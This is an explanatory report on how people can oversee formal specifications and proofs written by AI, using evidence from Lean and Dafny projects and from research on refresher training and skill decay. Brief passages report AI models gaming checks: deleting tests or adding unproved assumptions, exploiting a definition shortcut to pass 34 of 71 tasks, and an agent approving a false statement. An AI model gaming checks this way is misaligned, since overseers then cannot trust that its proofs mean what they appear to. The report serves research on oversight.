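A checker will accept a specification that is far too weak unless a test exposes the weakness, so this figure depends on the tests. Dafny can check a test using only the preconditions and postconditions, without looking at the code. For example, suppose a program searches a sorted list for a number and returns its position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. An AI writes only the postcondition "if the result is a position in the list, the item there is the number we wanted". A test requires a search of [1, 4, 4, 6] for 1 to return 0. The postcondition also allows 17, which is not a position in the list, so the checker can't prove that the result is 0 and rejects the specification. Running the program on the same test would have missed the fault, because the program does return 0.

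This catches missing clauses with little effort, but it covers only the cases that somebody thought of. The researchers supplied the tests, and the programs averaged about 23 lines. The researchers also had to forbid the models from cheating by deleting tests or adding unproved assumptions.

Other projects leave even more to AI. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing software, decides what to specify, writes the specifications and proves them in Lean, with almost no human work. The system produced more than 1,200 theorems about three projects and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the system's value than the number of theorems, since a theorem can be true without mattering to the software's owner.

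A 2026 presentation in *Lean* by de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives an example of what a short specification can leave out. An AI rewrote zlib, a data compression library, and proved that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, for anything smaller than a gigabyte. A compressor and decompressor that both left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. The AI's version also passed a test suite, so there is no reason to think it has this fault.

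Programmers report that their own work has changed. Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 activities and experiences, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, they reported:

- less splitting of problems into parts
- less use of a debugger (a tool for running code one step at a time)
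- less searching of documentation and less technical talk with colleagues
- less deep focus, less sense of control over the code, and more switching between tasks.

Ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code differed little. The changes were larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience.

To split a problem into parts, a programmer has to say what each part must do, which is a kind of informal specification. Programmers who do this less often probably get less practice at specifying. However, these are the impressions of volunteers, most of whom had used AI for only one or two years, and nobody tested their skills.

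### One line for Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians now divide the work in a similar way. Formalising a theorem means writing its statement and proof in a language such as Lean. The statement serves as a specification that the proof has to meet.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a 2026 post on the Xena blog about Lean, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how easily a formal version can go wrong. His two lines of code look like the theorem but refer to "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement.

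A statement can also be too easy to prove. As a joke on a forum for Lean users, Jireh Loreaux added a line that made every power equal to 1 (Lean Zulip chat archive, 2023). The theorem below it still looked like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it now meant only that 1 + 1 is not 1. Loreaux imagined somebody hiding such a line among 500 files.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and reviewed one another's statements. Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, says that people's only mathematical guidance was an occasional remark about which part to do next.

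Software did most of the checking. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file. That file used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts have checked carefully. This would have exposed a trick like Loreaux's. The agents' theorem also implied Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a second, separately written proof checker accepted every step. Buzzard also compiled the code, after Anthropic lent him access to a 96-core computer.

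People therefore had very little to read. The final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Lean has checked every step that leads to it. The proof uses many advanced ideas that the agents had to define for themselves, but some of those definitions could be wrong without affecting the result.

The definitions matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate results for something else. The project's documentation warns that its versions of several famous theorems are restricted and that nobody should cite them as the general theorems. It also says the work "has not been refereed as mathematics".

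The agents' reviews of one another were useful but fallible. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed it and found a counterexample. That evening, after a colleague objected, an agent discovered that it had approved a second false statement. These mistakes could have wasted time but could not have made the final theorem wrong, because a false statement cannot be proved.

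Other projects have given people more to check. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a proof of a theorem about three-dimensional shapes. Mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the most important intermediate statements, and the comparator tool checked the result against statements that used only Mathlib. Auguste Poiroux wrote in the Lean Zulip chat (2025) that people had checked the critical statements of an earlier AI formalisation by hand.

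### 5,600 lines of definitions

A finite group is a finite collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the first complete formal proof of the theorem. Over 24 days, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43 million lines of Lean.

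Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires defining every group on the list, whereas stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only arithmetic. In a post on Xena, Buzzard estimates that the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. They are in a library that AI wrote, and most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. As of 12 November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

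Somebody at Axiom may have checked the definitions. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists eight people who contributed mathematics. Axiom also consulted group theory experts about the errors it had found in the published proof, including 34 noteworthy departures from the record. But correcting a proof is different from checking definitions.

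Buzzard argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false and therefore impossible to prove.

This argument works well for groups missing from the list but not for extra ones. A theorem that every finite simple group is on a list remains true if the list is too long. If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial. Agents do exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. A shortcut that large seems unlikely here, since the agents needed 43 million lines, but the length of the proof doesn't rule out one extra group.

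Mathematicians can test for extra groups by proving known facts about each definition. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proved that each is simple and how many elements it has. Some different simple groups are equally large, so Höhn distinguished two families of this kind by counting elements of a particular type.

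These constructions are separate from Axiom's, so someone would still have to prove that the two sets of definitions describe the same groups. Comparing them with an older statement written by people would also help. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented one in Lean long before anyone had a formal proof.

People overseeing software can use the same method. Before accepting a sorting specification, they can ask for a proof that the only permitted output for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3]. The proof would fail if the specification required only that the output be in order. The person needs to choose a revealing example and know the right answer, but doesn't have to write the proof.

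Sometimes the formal theorem isn't the one people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

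### Does an overseer need to know how to code?

People disagree about how to train overseers for this work. One side thinks people can't specify well unless they can read, write and debug code. Rinta-Kahila, for example, warns that programmers need hands-on experience to understand the foundations. A Mathlib rule quoted by Anthropic also fits this view, since it requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them.

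A formal specification is a kind of code, so a reader has to know, for example, that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Debugging also gives people practice at asking which inputs would make something fail, which is how they find a clause missing from a specification. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who learned with AI did worse than those who learned without it, most of all at finding errors.

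The other side wants to spend the time differently. Roychoudhury and colleagues conclude from their round tables that future engineers need to understand specifications deeply enough to judge them, but "need not" become experts in formal methods. Participants had noticed that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little scrutiny, which makes checking it by hand an unreliable safeguard.

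Two literature reviews support this emphasis on specification. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, argues that the reliability of AI-assisted software now depends more on careful specification than on the models' ability. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, makes a similar case for large business systems but accepts that specification may not be worth the effort for a simple prototype. Neither review establishes what people must learn to specify well.

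The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect engineers to weigh conflicting evidence from tests, specifications and programs, which they can hardly do without reading code. The two sides still disagree about how much code people need to write and debug themselves.

The experiment by Carreira and colleagues, in which 14 students did Dafny exercises with and without ChatGPT, gives some idea of where people still struggle when they have AI. Each exercise had two parts. In one, students received a specification and wrote a program to meet it. In the other, they received a description in English and wrote both the specification and the program. These are the average grades out of 20:

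| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program for a given specification | 9.90 | 19.52 | 9.62 |
| Write the specification and the program | 8.82 | 15.26 | 6.44 |

Students who used ChatGPT got nearly full marks when they were given a specification, but did worse when they also had to write it. One task was to add a list of items to a tree, a structure that stores data in order. Someone specifying this task can easily require that all the new items end up in the tree but forget to require that the old ones stay there.

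This fits the idea that specifying is what remains difficult once AI can write the program. But the two parts involved different programs, so one may have been harder. The model, GPT-4.1, is also well behind current models, and those might have closed the gap. All the students could already program, so we can't tell from the experiment how people who can't program would do.

Carreira and colleagues summarise a study of 64 students in a formal modelling course who could use ChatGPT all semester. The students sent only 293 messages in total, mostly in one early session, and 57% feared that relying on ChatGPT too much would hinder their learning.

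Earlier evidence supports the coding side less than one might expect. Among the 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written postconditions, those with more years of experience were no more accurate. But they were all programmers, so experience may still be essential in the first year or two and stop helping after that.

Nobody seems to have tested whether learning to code makes people better at checking specifications. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to two courses of equal length, one entirely on specification and the other split between specification and coding, then compare how well each group finds deliberately inserted faults in unfamiliar specifications without AI. For now, it is reasonable to teach overseers to read code, because they can't read a formal specification without that skill. It is plausible that they also need years of practice writing programs, but this hasn't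 been tested.

### The case for letting the skill go

All this training would be wasted if AI soon became better than people at judging specifications. That is a serious possibility, partly because people are not very good at it. The Python programmers recognised only 49% of the incorrect postconditions, so an AI reviewer could do better without being perfect.

AI reviewers can also read every definition, test thousands of inputs and try to prove each fact that should follow, which people rarely have time to do. The tests that Faria and colleagues used automatically reject many weak specifications. Once experts have checked a library such as Mathlib, everyone can build on it without checking it again, as the Fermat project did.

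Tanner reports that keyhole surgeons now rarely need to open the abdomen when something goes wrong. Similarly, if AI learns to find and repair its own bad specifications, an overseer who can do so by hand may rarely be needed.

### Errors that the author and the checker share

An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the AI author. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the faults that got past the first, 5% will get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% will get through, as many as with one reviewer.

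There is evidence of such overlaps. In the review of 300 Lean specifications, a person found nine errors that AI judges, tests and the agents' proofs had all missed. Automatic repair can make matters worse. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (Wu, Mendes and Abreu, 2025) presents a tool that changes a program until it meets its specification, on the assumption that the specification is right. If the specification were wrong, the tool could turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

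This is a good reason not to rely on AI review alone at present, but not a permanent one. Developers can reduce the overlap by using different models or by making the checker work differently. In the Fermat project, one agent computed a case and caught a mistake that another had made when reasoning about it. People also share blind spots with AI, since both learn from much of the same writing and can settle on the obvious reading of an ambiguous sentence.

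Researchers could measure how much people's and agents' mistakes overlap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes rechecking a random sample of comparisons between formal and informal statements to see how often people and agents each get them wrong. Agents may already make fewer of these mistakes than people. The sample would have to include faults that both tend to miss, or the recheck would make both look more reliable than they are.

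### Questions that only people can settle

The other reply is that an AI, however intelligent, can't know what a particular person wants if that person hasn't decided. When the search program looks for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6], the test accepts either position 1 or position 2. That may be fine for a customer who only wants to know whether 4 is there, but not for one who wants the earliest of several payments.

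People will still have to make these decisions however good AI becomes, but that preserves less of the specification skill than it seems to. An AI can put the choice to the customer, much as TiCoder does, and the customer can answer without reading any Dafny. People might therefore not have to read or write formal specifications.

The arrangement depends on the AI asking the right question. The Finnish accountants left a requirement off their list because they no longer knew the task existed. An AI that had studied their old software might have reminded them of it, but without that reminder they could not have noticed the omission.

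The reply is weaker in mathematics. The definition of a simple group doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and an AI can read it in a textbook. People decide which theorems are worth proving, but AI could eventually take over completely the work of checking that formal definitions agree with the textbook.

Roychoudhury and colleagues expect programmers to remain liable for the correctness and security of code that agents write. That liability would give overseers a strong reason to understand what they approve, but it wouldn't give them the ability to do so. The law could also change if AI reviewers proved more reliable.

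The comparison with surgery also has a weakness. Surgeons usually find out when an operation has gone wrong, so they could see whether the newer methods were working. A specification with a missing clause may cause no trouble until someone encounters the case it leaves out. Without deliberate tests, an organisation could stop maintaining the skill too early and not notice for years.

To find out when people can safely lose their specification skills, researchers would have to test AI reviewers on specifications with known faults, including the kinds that AI authors produce and other AI reviewers miss. Someone has to decide what counts as a fault, so at least some people need to keep these skills until such tests show that the others can do without them.

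## Keeping rarely used medical skills: trials of refresher training

An organisation that wants its staff to keep a rarely used skill has to decide how often they should practise it. Researchers have tested this most directly with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a rescuer pumps the chest of someone whose heart has stopped and gives them breaths. Hospital staff have to be able to do it immediately, although many seldom need to. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) followed American nursing students. Of the 355 who described their experience, only 16 performed CPR on a real patient during the study.

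CPR is also easy to score. A training manikin records how deep and fast each compression is, so researchers don't have to rely on an instructor's impression.

### How fast the skill fades

Staff usually retrain in resuscitation every year or two, but their skills often decline within three months of a course, according to the American Heart Association's teaching guidelines, *Part 12* (2025).

The nursing students all held a CPR certificate when they joined the study, but none of the four groups had an average score that reached the pass mark of 75 out of 100. The group averages ranged from 55 to 62 for compressions and from 16 to 23 for breaths. The study has no scores from the end of their certificate courses, so some students may have lost the skill and others may never have had it.

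*The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* summarises a study of 205 medical students at different times after CPR training. Average retention was 90% at one month, 74% at a year and a half, 62% at two and a half years and 61% at three and a half years. Each figure comes from a different group of students, so the groups tested later may have been weaker from the start.

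In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students who did not practise became significantly worse at compressing the chest deeply enough between nine and twelve months. Those who practised for six minutes a month maintained or improved their skills over the whole year. These studies measured different things, so they don't give a single rate at which CPR skills fade.

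### Monthly, quarterly or yearly practice

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned people to practise CPR every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. The participants were nurses from intensive care, emergency, operating rooms and ordinary wards at a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario, according to the trial's registration (Health Sciences North, *Optimal Training Frequency for Attainment and Maintenance of High-quality CPR*).

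In each session, a nurse did two minutes of CPR on a manikin with visual feedback and advice from a coach. Nurses who fell short of "excellent CPR" tried again, up to three attempts in total. To count as excellent, at least 90% of compressions had to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at least 90% had to be at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and the chest had to rise fully after at least 90%. These are the results for 167 nurses after a year:

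| Practice schedule | Nurses who performed excellent CPR |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Once a year | 15% |

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the other three, which are harder to rank against one another. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 42 nurses, so the gap between 26% and 15% is only about five people and could easily be due to chance.

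The hospital wanted to find the longest interval between practice sessions that would keep nurses' skills up to standard. Even with monthly practice, 42% of the nurses fell short. But the standard was strict. A nurse with 89% of compressions at the right depth would have failed, so small differences in skill can produce large differences in the share who pass.

The monthly group also had far more practice in total, so the trial can't show whether the short gaps or the extra sessions helped. This may not matter to a hospital choosing a schedule, since monthly training provides both. Dropout is a bigger concern. The American Heart Association notes that more frequent sessions reduced attendance in this trial. If the least motivated nurses left the monthly group, the 58% is an overestimate.

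Other trials also found that refreshers help, but their results differ on how often people need them. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six months, and suggest that every six may be enough. However, overall scores in the later assessments averaged about 95% or more, which left little room for one schedule to do better.

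*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) describes the second stage of the study of nursing students. For a year, students had refreshers every three months, every six months or on a personal schedule. Software set the personal schedules. It used each student's past scores to predict when their compression score would drop to the pass mark, and booked the next session for that date. The gap between sessions could be anything from a week to six months.

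After the year, students on the three-month and personal schedules did better at compressions than those on the six-month schedule, by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the first gaps the software set between sessions were close to either a week or six months, which suggests that people differ widely in how much practice they need. Only 225 of the original 475 students finished this stage, mostly because the others had graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikin, funded the study, and the US Air Force laboratory that developed the scheduling software took part in it.

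There is less evidence that refreshers save lives. The American Heart Association cites one study in which infant deaths fell after staff began practising newborn resuscitation for three to five minutes a week. The study was not randomised, so other changes in care could have caused the fall.

### Spacing practice out

People usually remember more when they spread practice over time than when they do it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. The best gap between sessions depends on how long the knowledge has to last.

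Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as that Norway is the European country that eats the most spicy Mexican food. Everyone studied until they had answered each question correctly once. They had one review between a few minutes and 105 days later, in which they answered each question twice and saw the correct answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review.

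| Time from review to test | Estimated best gap before the review | Gap as a share of that time | Gain in recall over reviewing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The gains in the last column are for the best gaps tested, which were 1, 11, 21 and 21 days. A gap that was too long did much less harm than one that was too short.

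Suppose an engineer learns the rules of a specification language on 1 January, will need them exactly a year later, and has time for one review. If *g* is the gap in days before the review, the time from review to use is 365 − *g*. The best gap is about 8% of that time:

*g* = 0.08 × (365 − *g*)

This gives a *g* of 27, so the engineer should review the rules on 28 January. Reviewing them a few weeks late would do less harm than reviewing them on 2 January.

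One review is unlikely to be enough. On the curve that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their data, recall after 350 days is only about 19%, even with the best gap. In the example, the engineer also knows when the knowledge will be needed. A nurse doesn't know when a patient's heart will stop, so needs sessions throughout the year.

Medical trials give some support for spacing out training sessions. The American Heart Association describes one in which ambulance staff learned to resuscitate children in either four weekly sessions or two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating infants and at inserting a needle into bone to give drugs, but the groups did not differ in chest compressions.

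The nursing students had their first four sessions a day, a week, a month or three months apart, depending on their group. By the fourth session, the daily and weekly groups were better at chest compressions than the groups with longer gaps. The daily and weekly groups then got worse over the next three to six months, while the others did not, and the early difference disappeared. Oermann and colleagues suggest starting with sessions a few days apart and then lengthening the gaps.

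Waldolf, Dion and colleagues (2023), in *The timing of booster sessions may not improve resuscitation skill retention*, tried to apply the research on spacing by giving hospital staff a ten-minute refresher three weeks after a CPR course, eight weeks after it or not at all. Four months after the course, the 73 people who finished the trial showed no significant difference between groups. Average scores on a 13-point checklist had risen slightly in all three.

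This result doesn't show that refreshers are useless. The smallest group had only 16 people, and everyone took a test straight after the course, which may have served as practice. The final test also used the same scenario. The researchers had meant to schedule both refreshers within the first 10% to 30% of the time before the final test, but the later one came almost halfway through.

### Tests instead of rereading

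Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. In *Test-enhanced learning* (2006), students who had reread the material remembered more after five minutes than those who had taken tests on it, but the tested students remembered substantially more after two days or a week. Rereading also made students more confident that they would remember, so their confidence did not reliably indicate which method worked better.

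In 2009, Larsen, Butler and Roediger compared testing with studying. They taught resident doctors in paediatrics and emergency medicine about two conditions: status epilepticus, a dangerously long seizure, and myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Each resident was randomly assigned to take short-answer tests on one condition and study a review sheet on the other. After each test, the residents saw an answer sheet containing the same information as the review sheet.

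The residents did this straight after the lesson and twice more, about two weeks apart. More than six months later, the 40 who completed the study scored 39% on the condition they had been tested on and 26% on the one they had reread. Each resident used both methods, so differences between people can't explain the gap.

Tests with feedback worked much better than rereading, but even with three sessions in the first month, the residents scored less than half marks. The study measured their knowledge about treating patients, not their ability to do it.

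An overseer will rarely see the same specification twice, so it matters whether testing helps people answer new questions. In *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying*, Butler had people read passages and then either reread them or take tests. A week later, some of them had to draw conclusions that the earlier questions had not covered, including in different subjects, and those who had taken tests did better. The experiments used short texts and a one-week delay, so they can't show how long the benefit lasts.

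### Which skills fade fastest

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, summarises their estimates of the average loss, in standard deviations:

| Kind of task | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Mental, such as solving problems | 1.15 |
| Physical | 0.75 |
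| Scored on accuracy | 1.02 |
| Scored on speed | 0.33 |
| Continuous, such as tracking a moving target | 1.04 |
| A fixed series of steps, such as dismantling a rifle | 0.71 |

A loss of one standard deviation would take an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the original group. Losses tended to grow with time, but half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

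The averages also mix very different tasks. People lost more skill in studies with gaps of up to a week (1.01) than in studies with gaps of one to three months (0.65). Going longer without practice doesn't restore a skill, so the tasks or the people must have differed between these studies.

Tatel searched the literature from the same period again but kept only studies of skills that involve movement. In those studies, the loss within the first week was just 0.13. Some of the earlier estimate came from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget much faster than a practical skill.

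A more recent analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered 111 results from workplace-relevant training. The average loss was only 0.38, but people again lost the most skill on tasks that required mental work and little physical effort. They lost more on fixed series of steps than on continuous tasks, the opposite of the 1998 result. Arthur and colleagues had suspected that the earlier result was misleading, because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental.

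People also tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. Tatel reports the opposite pattern for one of the three measures of complexity.

The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is the published version of Tatel's work and draws on 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. Occasional chances to use the skill may slow the loss. The review covers only skills that involve movement, so its figures don't apply directly to judging specifications.

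It is unclear from these reviews how quickly people would lose that skill. It is mental work that depends on accuracy, which suggests rapid loss, but it is also complex, which suggests slower loss.

### From resuscitation to specifications

CPR is the same task every time. The right compression depth and rate don't depend on the patient's wishes, and a screen can show a mistake within seconds. An overseer of AI work gets a new problem with each specification and may have to notice that a clause is missing. No instrument can detect the omission unless somebody already knows what the specification should require.

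The advantage of testing over rereading probably carries over to overseers. The residents had to recall facts and treatments, which is closer to an overseer's work than chest compressions are, and Butler found that testing also helped people answer new questions. The residents got their feedback from an answer sheet after each test, so people don't seem to need the manikin's instant feedback to benefit. Overseers could get similar feedback from exercises with deliberately planted faults. Rereading a guide to common specification errors might only make them feel prepared.

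Spacing probably carries over as well, since it helps with both facts and practical skills, but the exact gaps may not. Cepeda and colleagues measured memory for single facts, which is comparable to remembering what "until" means in temporal logic. They didn't test anything like finding a missing clause, which also requires deciding which cases to try.

Repeating the same exercise is reasonable for CPR, but overseers would soon learn the answers, much as pilots know what their recurrent checks will cover. Someone would have to write new faults for each session.

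Overseers also have an advantage over nurses, because they can usually do a few exercises before an important review, while a nurse can't practise with a patient waiting. Tatel describes early experimenters who learned to type or juggle, stopped for years and then started again. They had got worse, but they relearned the skill much faster than they had first learned it. Nobody has tested whether judgement comes back as quickly as typing.

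The trials give no reason to think that a month is the right interval for specification practice. Scheduling each person's next session according to their last results would avoid choosing one interval for everyone, but it requires a reliable score. A manikin measures dozens of compressions in a minute, whereas a session with ten specifications gives only ten answers. Someone who judges 70% of specifications correctly in the long run could easily get anywhere from five to nine right in one session, so a date based on that session alone would depend mostly on luck.

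## A practice regime for people who oversee specifications

No published trial appears to have tested a complete practice regime for overseers. The evidence supports trying six activities together, but researchers have tested most of them only on other skills:

| Activity | Tested on specifications? | Tested on other skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification before seeing the AI's draft | No | Yes, with no clear gain in learning |
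| Construct a behaviour that exposes a flaw | Yes, with no significant benefit in a single session | Not directly |
| Judge specifications with seeded faults | Only as a test, not as training | Yes, it helped students learning logic |
| Space the sessions out | No | Yes, it helps with facts and resuscitation |
| Write some programs by hand | No | Partly, in mathematics teaching |
| Take a regular unaided test with consequences | No | Partly, since nobody has separated the effect of the test from that of practice |

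### Writing first, then comparing

Overseers who start from an AI's draft get no practice at deciding what a specification should contain. For some real projects, they could write their own specification before opening the AI's.

Trying first did not significantly improve learning in the small trial with graduate students. The better argument for it is that wrong advice changes decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), some people made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions and others made them without. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestions made the wrong decision significantly more often than those who didn't. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, without reasons, experienced tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and members of the public in 76%.

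People may stick to their standards better if they state them. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool for instructors who check AI-written feedback on students' programs. The instructors demonstrate what they want and update their criteria as they work. The feedback they approved with this tool matched their criteria more closely than feedback approved with an ordinary tool (0.91 against 0.57, where 1 is presumably a perfect match), without significantly more effort. This doesn't show that the criteria were good.

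Since doctors sometimes gave up correct diagnoses they had already committed to, overseers also need a good way to compare the two drafts. Suppose the overseer's sorting specification has both the order clause and the counting clause, and the AI's has only the order clause. For the input [3, 1, 3], the AI's draft accepts the output [ ] and the overseer's rejects it. The overseer can then ask which verdict is right instead of which draft looks more professional.

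Software can find such cases in some notations. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system that looks for behaviours that some candidate temporal formulas accept and others reject. The user says whether each behaviour is acceptable, and each answer eliminates the formulas that conflict with it.

The AI's draft may also remind the overseer of something they left out. Capozucca and colleagues found weak evidence that ChatGPT helped students identify which operations a specification needed, although it didn't help them write the operations.

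Writing examples is a good way to begin. In *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) used Examplar, a tool in which students write examples of what a program should do before they write the program. The tool runs the examples on a correct program and on several faulty ones. The example "the median of [1, 2, 3] is 2" is true, but it would not expose a program that calculates the mean, which is also 2. Earlier research found that such exercises help students understand a problem, but those students were learning to program, not to write formal specifications.

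### Looking for a behaviour that breaks the rules

Drawing routes in the capture-the-flag experiment did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because it directed people's attention to winning routes. The regime should therefore include a different version of the exercise.

Overseers could instead spend three minutes trying to satisfy the specification while defeating its purpose, and approve it only if they fail. The participant who imagined a robot trying to get caught took a similar approach. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such cases, but nobody has tested whether the training works.

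Software can also supply the cases. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), tested a tool called PICK, which shows people concrete behaviours that distinguish between several candidate specifications. People accept or reject each behaviour, and the tool drops candidates that conflict with their answers.

One test used regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of text patterns. In one problem, only 22% of people who chose from a list of candidates picked the right one, compared with 60% to 72% of those who classified examples. In another, none of the candidates was right. People who chose from the list realised this 26% of the time, while those who classified examples rejected every candidate 66% to 70% of the time. None of the 13 people in the list group who regularly used regular expressions got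 both problems right.

PICK also helped people with little or no knowledge of temporal logic. They found the right formula in 56% of cases, while people trained in the logic had written the right one in 43% to 44% of cases in the earlier Brown studies. The tasks differed, because PICK's candidates always included the right formula. People typically classified 8 to 13 behaviours per problem, according to *Eventually, Understanding*, a March 2026 talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues.

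These results are a good reason to use such tools in real reviews. In practice sessions, overseers should still search for cases themselves, because a behaviour chosen to separate the candidates may not reveal a clause missing from all of them.

### Practising on faulty specifications

Finding planted mistakes has helped people learn logic, a related skill. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2025) describes an experiment with 155 undergraduates who used logic-teaching software. Students who fixed errors in worked examples did significantly better on a later test than students who received passive examples. Completing missing steps also helped, so the benefit may come from having to do something with the example.

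The closest experiment on specifications is less encouraging. In *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification* (2024), Cunha, Macedo and colleagues gave 85 Portuguese undergraduates 12 faulty specifications in Alloy, a specification language, and up to five minutes to fix each one. The researchers randomly assigned students to get no hints or to see the location of the error, a counterexample or a description in words of the faulty specification. A week later, all the students wrote specifications from scratch without hints.

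Showing the location of the error helped during the first session, but no type of hint made a significant difference a week later. Every group had practised on faulty specifications, so the experiment can't show whether the practice itself helped. It does suggest that a counterexample may not be enough feedback. Cunha and colleagues propose combining hints with prompts for students to explain the error. Overseers could similarly write one sentence explaining which clause was wrong or missing.

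### How the LTL Tutor works

The LTL Tutor is the most developed practice tool for any of these skills. It uses the catalogue of errors in linear temporal logic that its makers at Brown helped compile. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

The tutor generates a random formula with at most four variables, such as "always (if Engine then eventually Headlight)". It translates the formula into an English sentence, in this case one meaning that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later. The learner must then choose the formula that matches the sentence.

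The tutor produces wrong answers by changing the correct formula to match known misconceptions. For example, a learner who thinks "always" is implied would leave it out. This table shows three wrong answers and two traces that help tell them apart. In trace A, the engine is on only in state 2 and the headlight never comes on. In trace B, the engine is on only in state 1 and the headlight only in state 2.

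| Answer | Misconception | Allows trace A? | Allows trace B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (if Engine then eventually Headlight) | None: this is correct | no | yes |
| if Engine then eventually Headlight | "Always" goes without saying | yes | yes |
| always (if Engine then Headlight) | "Eventually" goes without saying | no | no |
| eventually (if Engine then Headlight) | Confusion about which states the rule covers | yes | yes |

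Random changes would make worse questions. Replacing "if … then" with "and" gives a wrong formula, but few people would choose it because the sentence contains no "and". If somebody did, the tutor couldn't tell why.

When a learner picks a wrong answer, the tutor explains how the chosen formula differs from the correct one and shows a trace that exposes the mistake. It also has questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula, and learners can step through a trace one state at a time.

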